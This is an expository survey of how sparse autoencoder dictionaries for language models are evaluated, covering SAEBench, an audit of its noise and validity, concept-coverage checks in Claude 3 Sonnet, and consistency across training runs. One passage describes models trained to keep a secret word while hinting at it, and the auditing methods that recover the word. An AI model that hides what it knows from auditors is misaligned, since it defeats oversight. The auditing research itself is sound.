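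The researchers described each sentence by three attributes: the recipient (Mary), the repeated name (John) and which of the two comes first. They then built a supervised dictionary from averages. The entry for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation on sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. Adding the three relevant entries to the overall average approximates any activation. To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, they subtracted the entry for Mary and added the one for Anna. More than 80% of the time, the model gave the same answer after such an edit as when they inserted the activation from a real sentence with the new attribute. This shows that a short list of directions describes the task well, so SAEs can be compared against the supervised dictionary.

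The editing test doesn't require latents for these three attributes, because that would be unfair to SAEs that divide the task up differently. For each sentence, a search picks the latents that bring the activation closest to the target. SAEs trained only on the task sentences could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient, but they needed to edit more latents than the supervised dictionary did. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 latents or more to have a clear effect. They did about as well as a control trained on the task sentences with its decoder directions frozen at random values, which the ordinary task SAEs clearly beat.

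The study also found concepts that the model uses and the dictionary lacks. At one attention head, the activation carries both the recipient's name and the repeated name, and removing either one affects the model's answer by a similar amount. Across a wide range of widths and sparsity penalties, the task SAEs learned latents for many individual recipients but for few of the repeated names. Makelov and colleagues call this problem feature occlusion. The entries for repeated names in the supervised dictionary are slightly shorter than those for recipients, and when the researchers artificially shrank the recipients' part of the activation, the SAEs found more of the repeated names.

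Reconstruction error depends on the square of a vector's length, which helps explain why training favors the longer vectors. But the model relies on the two kinds of name about equally. Someone reading the latents would find clean ones for recipients and have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. The researchers noticed the omission only because they already had a list that included both names.

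The evidence comes from one task in one small model, and Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively. They also warn that a different set of attributes might describe the task equally well, so a dictionary could fail their tests because it uses those attributes instead. This objection is weaker for occlusion, because removing the repeated name changes the model's answer however the task is described.

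### One planted secret

Researchers can also train a known piece of information into a language model and test whether a dictionary reveals it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each version gives hints about one secret word but never outputs it. The word did not appear in the training conversations, so the model had to learn it from example hints.

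While each model gave hints about its secret word, the researchers applied a public SAE with about 16,000 latents and took the five latents with the highest average activation. For 55% of the models, one of those latents matched the secret word in at least one of ten attempts. A simpler method, the logit lens, converts a middle layer's activation directly into predictions of the next word. With five guesses per attempt, it succeeded for 75% of the models. A second language model that read only the hints guessed 95% of the words. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of secret in a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They found that SAEs helped an automated auditor, but less than the best methods that use only the model's text.

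These experiments test detection but provide little evidence about coverage. Suppose the secret is "smile". Deleting the latent for "smile" would turn a success into a failure, but we could delete almost any other latent without affecting the result. Deleting one that fires strongly on everything might even help, by freeing a place in the top five. A failure is equally hard to interpret, because the right latent may be in the dictionary but rank sixth.

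Many planted items could in principle serve as a sample of the model's concepts, but 20 common English nouns are not representative, because they are the kind of concept a dictionary is most likely to have learned. The SAE also came from Gemma Scope, whose dictionaries were trained before the secrets were planted, so it could succeed only because the original model already had a concept of smiling. A dictionary trained beforehand might have no latent for a secret that was new to the model, such as an unfamiliar goal.

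## What SAEBench found across 200 dictionaries, and how far its scores can be trusted

Most language models have no rulebook or planted secret to check a dictionary against, so researchers usually compare dictionaries by running several imperfect tests and looking for agreement. SAEBench made this routine by combining eight evaluations in a single script, which takes just under two hours per dictionary on one consumer graphics card after a one-time setup. Karvonen and colleagues then trained more than 200 SAEs and scored them with it.

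### The suite and its dictionaries

The evaluations fall into four groups. Loss recovered measures reconstruction, and automated interpretability measures readability. Sparse probing and absorption measure how precisely single latents match labelled concepts, which Karvonen and colleagues call concept detection. RAVEL, SCR, TPP and unlearning measure disentanglement, meaning whether different concepts have different latents.

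The dictionaries come in seven designs. Five are the ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs described earlier. The others are Gated SAEs, which change the network's structure, and P-anneal SAEs, which change the loss. Karvonen and colleagues trained each design with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, at L0 values from 20 to about 1,000, on one middle layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. They trained every SAE for a given model on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in score should come from the design and its settings.

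### Reconstruction did not predict the other scores

Among Gemma 2 2B dictionaries with 65,000 latents and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most of the differences disappeared, though P-anneal and ReLU still reconstructed worse than the others.

Matryoshka SAEs were only fifth on this list, but at the L0 values people normally use, they had the best scores on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, and the best or nearly the best on sparse probing. They led other designs by 30–40% on absorption and SCR. The order of the other designs changed too. For example, P-anneal SAEs had less absorption than Gated SAEs, although Gated SAEs reconstructed better. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, which draws on the sae-probes team's own data, similarly reports that newer designs' gains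 in reconstruction did not carry over to probing under difficult conditions, and cites SAEBench in support.

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, explain how a dictionary can reconstruct activations exactly even when its individual latents don't match single concepts. Their example is a simplified dictionary with no sparsity penalty, whose two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and each match one concept. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Either pair reconstructs every two-dimensional activation exactly, and a probe that uses both latents works equally well with either pair. But after the rotation each latent responds to both concepts, so a probe limited to one latent does worse.

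Something like this seems to happen in practice. Gupte and colleagues trained Pythia-160M on its own output for five generations and fine-tuned the original SAE on each new version of the model. Reconstruction largely recovered, compared with a control model trained on real text. The performance of probes on all the latents also recovered, but that of probes on only the best few latents did not.

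Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than other designs at L0 values above 200, and their advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a model this small represents professions and demographics too weakly for the labelled tests to work well. The ReLU design reconstructed worst, but with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 it had the best score of all on one-latent probing.

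In the December 2024 beta, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer designs. Karvonen and colleagues then improved their training method for ReLU SAEs, and in the March 2025 release ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any design. They think the earlier dictionaries scored well because so many of their latents were dead. Absorption occurs when a latent for a specific word, such as "short", fires in place of the latent for words starting with S, so a dictionary can score better because it never learned specific words.

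### Width and sparsity

The table gives the trends for six of the evaluations. The changes with width are for designs other than Matryoshka.

| Evaluation | Effect of a wider dictionary | L0 with the best scores |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | High |
| Readability | Better | Low |
| Sparse probing | Little consistent change | Moderate |
| Absorption | Worse | High |
| SCR | Mostly worse | Moderate |
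| TPP | Worse | High |

Matryoshka SAEs mostly avoided the losses. Their SCR scores generally improved with width, and their absorption got only slightly worse. Karvonen and colleagues also scored Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, which go up to a million latents, and again found that wider dictionaries had better reconstruction and readability but worse absorption, SCR and TPP.

SAEBench suggests that feature splitting makes wider dictionaries score worse on this test. If a wider dictionary divides gender among more latents, ablating 20 of them removes less of it. The drop could also occur because 20 latents are a smaller share of a wider dictionary, so SAEBench repeated the test with ablations of 5 to 500 latents. Most designs still got worse with width, although ReLU SAEs improved from a very low starting point. Training may also play a part, because the widest dictionaries were trained on no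 more data than the narrow ones.

A wider dictionary may well cover more of the model's concepts, but SCR would not measure the gain. Suppose that going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents splits gender into 60 latents and also adds clean latents for 10,000 new concepts. The biography tasks involve none of the new concepts, so the SCR score would change only because gender is harder to remove.

No single L0 was best on every metric, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50–150 as a compromise. TPP and RAVEL scores were highest at L0 values above 400, well outside the usual range, which the researchers had not expected. SCR did not show this pattern, even though SCR and TPP both ablate latents and measure the effect on probes.

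TPP gave another odd result when Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a randomly initialized copy. The trained model's SAEs did better on most measures, but the random model's did better on TPP. The researchers warn against reading much into this, because ordinary probes were right 94% of the time on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so the drops in accuracy that TPP measures start from different levels.

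### What the labelled tests leave out

Karvonen and colleagues list the lack of labelled data as the suite's first limitation. Six of the eight evaluations need labels or a chosen subject, and these cover only a fraction of each dictionary. One-latent probing uses at most 35 latents, one for each task. When ablating 20 latents per class pair or class, SCR uses at most 160 for its eight pairs and TPP at most 200 for its ten classes. Together, these three evaluations use fewer than 400 latents, or 0.6% of a dictionary with 65,536. RAVEL's mask can include more, but only latents active on the names of cities or Nobel laureates have any effect.

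Loss recovered and readability don't need labels, but as earlier sections showed, neither falls much when a rare concept is missing. A dictionary could therefore lose its latent for base64 text and score almost exactly the same on all eight evaluations.

SAEBench also does not combine its results into a single score. The evaluations have different scales and noise levels, and users care about different things, so any set of weights would be arbitrary. Suppose dictionary A recovers 0.99 of the loss and scores 0.20 on SCR, while dictionary B scores 0.97 and 0.30. B has the higher simple average, 0.635 to 0.595. But loss recovered might range only from 0.95 to 0.99 across all dictionaries, and SCR from 0.10 to 0.50. If we rescale each measure to run from 0 to 1 over its range, A has the higher average, 0.625 to 0.5.

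### Running the same test five times

Chanin, one of SAEBench's authors, audited six of its evaluations in 2026, including sae-probes, which was added to the suite after publication. The audit omits unlearning, which needs a chat model, and absorption, which tests for a single fault.

In the simplest check, Chanin ran every evaluation five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, which affects things like which latents or training examples a test uses. Any spread in the scores is therefore noise from the test. In the table, noise is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average score.

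| Evaluation | Noise | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.2% | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL (Disentangle) | 0.2% | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Readability | 0.5% | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SAEBench probing, one latent | 1.2% | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 4.4% | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 6.2% | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
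| TPP, 50 latents | 23% | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column is for someone who scores two dictionaries once each and wants 95% confidence that they differ. If one score has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so Chanin multiplies by 2.78, the value for a *t*-test with four degrees of freedom, instead of the usual 1.96:

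$$\text{smallest reliable difference} = 2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

TPP is especially noisy when few latents are ablated. Karvonen and colleagues ablate 20 latents for their main results, and at that number the average score was 0.045 with a standard deviation of 0.016. Two scores would have to differ by about 0.063, more than the average score itself, for the difference to be reliable. Chanin found similar patterns in three other public SAEs, including one for GPT-2 and one for Llama 3.1 8B.

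Karvonen and colleagues required every evaluation to be reproducible. Fixing the random seed makes the scores repeatable, but they still depend on which seed was chosen.

Noise like this matters more when people compare many dictionaries and keep the best. In a discussion of the beta release, Karvonen estimated that six SAEs with 16,000 latents cost about a dollar to train, and thought improving SAEs could be a good early target for automated AI research. If an AI agent scored 100 equally good dictionaries once each on TPP with 20 latents, the best score would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. That would be about 0.085 instead of 0.045, so the score would appear to have nearly doubled even though the agent had improved nothing.

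### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens, saving 28 checkpoints of each. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, readability and the main RAVEL score improved during training, but SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents ablated fell for all four SAEs.

TPP rose during training with ablations of up to 10 latents and fell with 50 or more. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even with 10 latents, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Over the 1.4 billion tokens in Chanin's fit, the larger decline totals about 0.09, three times the smallest reliable difference in the table. Someone using SCR to decide when to stop training would have stopped early.

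Karvonen and colleagues had also tracked scores during training, and found that most were nearly at their final level by 50 million tokens and then improved slowly. But they studied TopK and ReLU SAEs and stopped at 500 million tokens, a third as many.

Chanin considers a score plainly faulty if it falls with training. But Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption increases with training time, and if longer training also spreads gender over more latents, a lower SCR score would correctly reflect that. Deciding between these explanations requires dictionaries whose true quality is known.

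### Telling similar dictionaries apart

New SAE designs often differ from old ones in a single setting, and this was the hardest comparison in the audit. Chanin trained Matryoshka SAEs in four variants, which differed only in how many nested parts of the dictionary had to reconstruct the input at each training step. Each variant had three training runs from different random starts. Chanin then divided the variation in each score into three parts: differences between variants, differences between runs of the same variant, and changes between checkpoints within a run. The useful quantity is the first part's share:

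$$\text{signal share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{run}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

In simulations of pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 scores passed that mark on the real dictionaries:

| Score | Signal share |
|---|---|
| Share of live latents | 0.78 |
| Cosine similarity of the reconstruction | 0.40 |
| Explained variance | 0.39 |
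| Mean squared error | 0.39 |
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.27 |
| RAVEL (Disentangle) | 0.25 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.25 |

The first four describe reconstruction or count live latents, so only the other three measure anything about concepts. SCR with 10 latents had a share of 0.09, and SAEBench's own one-latent probing had 0.05. For nine of the 34 scores, each of the three sets of training runs had a different winner. Random winners would produce this result for about 13 scores, so the count alone proves nothing, but it shows that when a researcher trains each variant only once, the winner can depend on the training run.

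Even among the reliable scores, the best variant depended on the metric. The variant with one nested part always had the best reconstruction scores, while the one with two always scored best on sae-probes with five latents.

Larger differences between dictionaries are easier to detect. Across the four long-trained SAEs, which differed in both design and sparsity, the average rank correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44. Across the four Matryoshka variants it was 0.08, so one score's ranking barely helped predict another's. One-latent and ten-latent probing, two versions of the same test, had a correlation of −0.4. Any single correlation is rough because it comes from only four dictionaries, and Chanin had only three runs per variant and one language model.

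The results for very different designs are therefore more reliable than those for small variations. A 30–40% lead on SCR, for example, is well above the 3–6% noise from rerunning the test, though a higher SCR score may not mean a better dictionary.

### Comparing the scores with true recovery

Chanin used SynthSAEBench's artificial data to answer this question. The audit covers 35 SAEs, in five designs at seven sparsity levels, each with 4,096 latents for 16,384 true features. Chanin wrote artificial versions of the labelled tests, in which the concept to detect or remove is a true feature or a combination of two or three. This method cannot test Readability and RAVEL, because they need real text or a real language model.

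The table gives each evaluation's rank correlation with two measures of recovery, MCC and F1. MCC compares directions, and F1 compares when latents and features are active. A correlation of 1 would mean the evaluation ranks the SAEs in the same order as true recovery. The tasks in every column but the last use features common enough for the dictionary to have learned.

| Evaluation | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 | With MCC, features outside the dictionary's range |
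|---|---|---|---|
| Probing one feature, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Probing one feature, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 | 0.19 |
| Probing a combination, 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 | −0.22 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | −0.69 | 0.42 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.60 | −0.49 | 0.71 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.65 | 0.41 | Not tested |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | −0.42 | Not tested |

Probing scores followed MCC fairly well, but they saturated. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A probe can set its own threshold and combine several latents, so it can detect a feature almost perfectly even when no single latent matches that feature well.

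SCR correlated positively with recovery when few latents were ablated, but negatively when 50 or more were. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary from the directions of the 4,096 most common features, with an encoder that returned each feature's exact strength. With 10 latents ablated, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than this perfect dictionary.

A likely reason is that SCR ablates a fixed number of latents. The unwanted signal in these tasks is one feature or a combination of two, so a perfect dictionary has one or two latents for it. Ablating 10 latents therefore removes at least eight that represent other features, some of which may help the classifier with its real task. In a worse dictionary, more of the 10 may carry the unwanted signal. This would also explain why the correlation reverses for larger ablations and support Chanin's reading of the scores that fell during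 training. A fairer version could stop ablating once the unwanted signal is gone.

Even with 10 latents, SCR depended on details of the data. Chanin trained groups of five SAEs on three variants of SynthSAEBench, and SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Correlations across only five SAEs are unstable, but the lowest value came from data changed only so that features appeared 1.5 times as often. The batch size used to train SCR's internal classifier also mattered.

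Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP. The case is strong for TPP, which has high noise and near-zero correlation at 10 latents. It is weaker for SCR with few latents, where the correlation of 0.65 is comparable to probing's. SAEBench's broad conclusion about Matryoshka SAEs doesn't depend on either metric, because these SAEs also led on absorption and RAVEL. But the audit did not cover absorption, and RAVEL is less decisive than absorption.

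sae-probes did best overall. Chanin credits its 113 datasets, against five in SAEBench's original probing test, and the use of cross-validation to set the probe's penalty on large weights. It is still a partial test, because it ignores the decoder.

### Concepts outside the dictionary's range

The last column of the table comes closest to testing coverage. There are four times as many features as latents, so the SAEs cannot learn every feature, and Chanin assumes that they learn roughly the 4,096 most common. The control tasks test rarer features, so they show how an evaluation behaves on concepts that the dictionary probably lacks.

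Better dictionaries did not get consistently better probing scores on these features. Chanin takes this as a good sign, since a dictionary should not score well on features it lacks. But a rank correlation does not measure how high the scores were. If every dictionary detected a missing feature with 95% accuracy, the correlation could still be zero, and the scores would wrongly imply that all the dictionaries contained the feature.

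A probe can accurately detect a feature that the dictionary is missing if a related latent can stand in for it. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for golden retrievers, and that 2% of texts mention dogs, a quarter of which are golden retrievers. The dog latent fires on every text about golden retrievers and on only 1.5% of the others. A probe using the dog latent would therefore be right about 99% of the time on a balanced test against random texts. Its accuracy would drop to 50% if all the negative examples were about other dogs.

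Chanin found signs of such substitution. With the same control dictionaries included, the correlation between MCC and probing scores on single out-of-range features was 0.23 in the standard data and 0.73 when features appeared 1.5 times as often. Chanin attributes this to the probe using correlated latents in place of the missing ones. So whether a missing concept affects the probing score depends on how common the concept is and what else the dictionary contains.

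TPP with 10 latents had a higher correlation with quality for features outside the range than for those inside it. Chanin suggests TPP may be measuring how the SAE mixes learned and unlearned features. If so, a good TPP score on dentists and architects would not show that the dictionary has a latent for either. SCR had no equivalent control because features outside the range occurred together too rarely.

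A weakness of these controls is that Chanin assigned features to the dictionary by frequency without checking which ones each SAE had learned. MCC and F1 also don't penalize these dictionaries for features that have no latent, so an evaluation could agree perfectly with both and still measure only the quality of the latents.

### After the audit

The SAEBench software has changed less than the audit recommends. *SAE Bench*, the page for version 0.6.0, lists sae-probes alongside the original probing test but still includes SCR and TPP. It recommends training new designs at several sparsity levels, with comparable baselines, because many of the scores depend on L0.

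Researchers still use both ablation tests. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) reports SCR and TPP for pruned versions of Gemma 2 2B, with 2 to 500 latents ablated. Gupte and colleagues include both as supporting evidence but rely mainly on sparse probing.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) ran the suite on SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25, 50 or 500 million tokens. They covered four SAE designs and three language models, and kept the number of training steps the same. Reconstruction was almost the same with 25 million tokens as with 500 million. Scores for one-latent probing and TPP hardly changed with the amount of data, while those for readability, SCR and RAVEL varied without a consistent trend. Absorption was often lower with less data.

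Ghosh and colleagues conclude that SAEs can often work well enough with far less data than researchers normally use. But the audit raises the possibility that many of these scores cannot detect what the extra data improves. Ghosh and colleagues' comparison of latents is consistent with this. They paired the latents of each BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B with those of the version trained on 500 million tokens, and counted strict matches, in which both the encoder and decoder directions were similar. Only 2% of latents matched at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million. Two latents can fail a strict match and still respond to much the same concept, so these figures probably understate how much the dictionaries share. Still, dictionaries with similar scores can clearly have very different latents, and the scores don't show which concepts each one lacks.

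## Checking dictionaries against lists of known concepts and against each other

The most direct test of coverage is to list things the model demonstrably knows, such as the boroughs of London, and count how many have a latent in the dictionary. To look for concepts not on the list, researchers can compare two dictionaries, since a clean latent found in only one may indicate a concept missing from the other.

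### Looking for London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. All three had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance.

To check for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short phrase that named it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents fired on the last token. Claude described the five most active latents. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the latent responds to. The description "Mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just pass, but "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail because it mentions Feynman only as an example.

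Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. The researchers found latents in the largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs, and they found none for the other 13 or so.

Deleting the latent for one borough would lower this count from 19 to 18, a drop of about three percentage points. The human judgement also makes it harder to count another latent in place of the missing one. A latent for east London might let a probe distinguish text about Hackney from random text, but its description would not be specific to Hackney.

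Some of the 13 boroughs may have had a latent that the check missed, since the right latent could rank sixth, fire on a different token or have a poor description. Sonnet may also have no separate concept for some boroughs. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together specify New York City. If Sonnet represents Hackney as a combination like this, the lack of a Hackney latent doesn't mean the dictionary missed a concept.

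### How rare a concept can be

The researchers then ran the check on four categories of 100 to 200 concepts each: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single-word names with few other meanings, and estimated how common each name was by searching text similar to the SAEs' training data. The search overcounted a few names, such as the element lead.

Common elements almost always had a latent, and rare ones mostly did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the relation was similar in all four categories. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below

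$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}}$$

The table applies this rule to the three dictionaries.

| Latents | Dead | Live | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones, so it captures concepts only about 11 times rarer. By the same rule, capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents.

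Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also predict that dictionaries learn common concepts first, but their theory guarantees much less. If the $r$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $r^{-1.5}$, the guaranteed number of concepts grows only as the cube root of the width. With eight times as many latents, the theory guarantees twice as many concepts. In their simulations, dictionaries recovered far more than this minimum.

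Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the frequency that mattered was in the SAE's training text or in Sonnet's, because the two were similar. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg provide some evidence that the SAE's text matters. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different selections of text, using the same two embedding models. Only 26–59% of the latents in one dictionary had a match in another, and latents that were common in both selections were more likely to match.

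If an SAE's training text determines which concepts it learns, specialised dictionaries can cover rare concepts with fewer latents. Suppose a drug's name appears once in 100 million tokens of ordinary text but once in 100,000 tokens of medical text. By Anthropic's rule, a general dictionary would need about 100 million live latents for an even chance of including the drug, and a medical dictionary only about 100,000. The medical SAEs that O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby trained reconstructed medical text better than general ones. Counting how many drugs and diseases have a latent in each kind of dictionary would test the prediction more directly.

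The four categories also need a control. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs for untrained language models also learn single-word latents. A latent for "zinc" in such an SAE would probably pass Anthropic's check, even though the untrained model has learned nothing about zinc. Some of Sonnet's latents clearly respond to more than a word, since the one for the Golden Gate Bridge also fires on pictures of it. But the share of elements or vegetables with a latent would be more informative if compared with the share in an SAE trained on a randomised model.

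### Matching latents to classes on a map

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) shows how much a control can change the meaning of such a count. The study used vectors from AlphaEarth, a Google model that summarises a year of satellite observations of each 10-metre square of land in 64 numbers. Existing maps label these squares with classes such as cropland, water or a soil type, and 159 classes were common enough to score.

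A class counts as matched if at least one latent separates its squares from others with an AUC of 0.60 or more. A latent that marks a class by being inactive on its squares also counts. Each dictionary in the table has 1,024 latents, with about 16 active per square, and its scores come from a single training run.

| Representation | Classes matched at 0.60 | Classes matched at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
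| The 64 raw numbers | 151 | 147 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 146 | 126 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 140 | 116 |
| SAE with a frozen random decoder | 129 | 110 |
| Random dictionary with no training | 120 | 88 |
| ReLU SAE | 111 | 87 |

The BatchTopK SAE matched 140 of the 159 classes (88%), which is less impressive given that a random dictionary matched 75%. The ReLU SAE matched fewer classes than the random dictionary, even though it explained 93% of the variance. The model's raw activations did better than every SAE, but they are hard to interpret because a typical one is aligned with 12 of the 20 broad groups into which the researchers sorted the classes.

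The low threshold is part of the reason. If a latent fires on a fraction $q$ of a class's squares and nowhere else, its AUC is

$$0.5 + \frac{q}{2}$$

so it needs to fire on only 20% of the squares to reach 0.60. A class can therefore count as matched when its best latent misses four-fifths of it. With a standard this low, several latents may match the same class, and deleting the best one would often leave the count unchanged.

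The comparison also depends on how matches are counted. Benson and colleagues considered crediting each latent or raw number with only its best class. This would have made the SAEs look much better, because the raw representation has only 64 numbers and so could match at most 64 classes. The SAEs lose that advantage when every latent or raw number is credited with all the classes it matches.

### Latents that only one training run finds

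Comparing dictionaries with each other doesn't require a list of known concepts. Suppose two SAEs train on the same data and differ only in their random starting weights. If one ends up with a clean latent that the other lacks, the other has probably missed a concept.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize total cosine similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs for Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents each, shared 42% of their latents, and two for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 each, shared 30%.

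Some unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of longer words. Wider dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents, and longer training increased the overlap.

Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement when they trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They compared only decoder directions and used a different model, layer and width, so the two results need not conflict. About half of the latents were stable, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in no more than 5% of runs. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

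The unstable latents fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Many concerned spelling, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. Removing a set of stable latents raised the model's loss more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

A latent can be unstable even when the other runs missed nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial 32-dimensional activations from 80 true features with unrelated directions and 20 that lay in the same plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly on every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The runs found roughly the same plane but divided it differently. The unstable latents in GPT-2 also occupied similar subspaces from run to run, so some of the disagreement there may have the same cause.

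### Consistency as a score

Several researchers now want agreement between training runs to be a standard measure of quality. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) propose calculating the MCC between two trained dictionaries, using the second in place of the true features. On artificial data with 16 true features in eight dimensions, this score followed the same trend during training as recovery of the true features. TopK SAEs recovered those features with an MCC of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs.

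On language-model activations, their TopK SAEs had a consistency of about 0.80. This is an average similarity, so it isn't directly comparable to the 30% and 42% reported by Paulo and Belrose, which are shares of latents above a similarity threshold of 0.7. For example, if 60% of latents have a perfect match and the other 40% have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the average is 0.80, but only 60% pass the threshold. The two teams also used different models and training settings, though Paulo and Belrose also found TopK SAEs less consistent than ReLU ones.

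Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replace the encoder with an algorithm that searches for the best activation values for each input. On activations from four vision and language models, the resulting dictionary directions were 17.6% more consistent than the average of six SAE designs. Across 16 kinds of artificial data, the correlation between consistency and true recovery was 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activation values. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, recommends that researchers report stability across runs and treat a dictionary as one valid decomposition among several.

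High consistency between runs is good evidence that latents are not just products of the particular starting weights, but it does not measure coverage. Two runs that learn the same 10,000 common concepts would get a perfect score no matter how many rare ones they both miss, and deleting the latent for Arabic script from both dictionaries would not lower it.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. It scored slightly better on one-latent probing (0.673 against 0.656) and slightly worse on SCR and TPP. But stable latents tend to be the more common ones, so selecting for stability probably leaves out rare concepts that only a few runs find.

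### New latents and finer versions of old ones

A wider dictionary contains latents that a narrower one lacks, but not all of them cover new concepts. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two more specific ones in the next and eleven in the largest. These additional latents divide a concept that the smallest dictionary already covered. The two larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes, which seem to cover a new concept, since nothing related appeared nearby in the smallest.

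In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues separate the two cases with a method called stitching. They add a latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one and check whether reconstruction improves. An improvement means the latent carries new information. If reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had a latent for the same thing, which the larger dictionary's version can replace.

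Suppose a token about San Francisco has the activation $s$, of length 1, and the small dictionary reconstructs it exactly. Adding a latent for San Francisco restaurants that points in almost the same direction doubles the reconstruction to about $2s$, so the squared error rises from 0 to about 1. Replacing the old latent with the new one brings the error back to about 0. Suppose another token, about an earthquake in the city, has the activation $s + e$, where $e$ is perpendicular to $s$ and also has length 1. The small dictionary reconstructs only $s$, which leaves a squared error of 1, and adding a latent in direction $e$ removes that error.

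The number of latents from the larger dictionary that improve reconstruction when added to the smaller one roughly indicates how much the smaller one lacks. This count misses concepts that both dictionaries lack. A latent can also reduce the error without matching a concept, so someone still has to check what the added latents respond to.

Stitching also doesn't show which dictionary has the right units. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a first. It split a latent for Einstein into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people. This suggests that the latents of a wide dictionary can be combinations of simpler ones.

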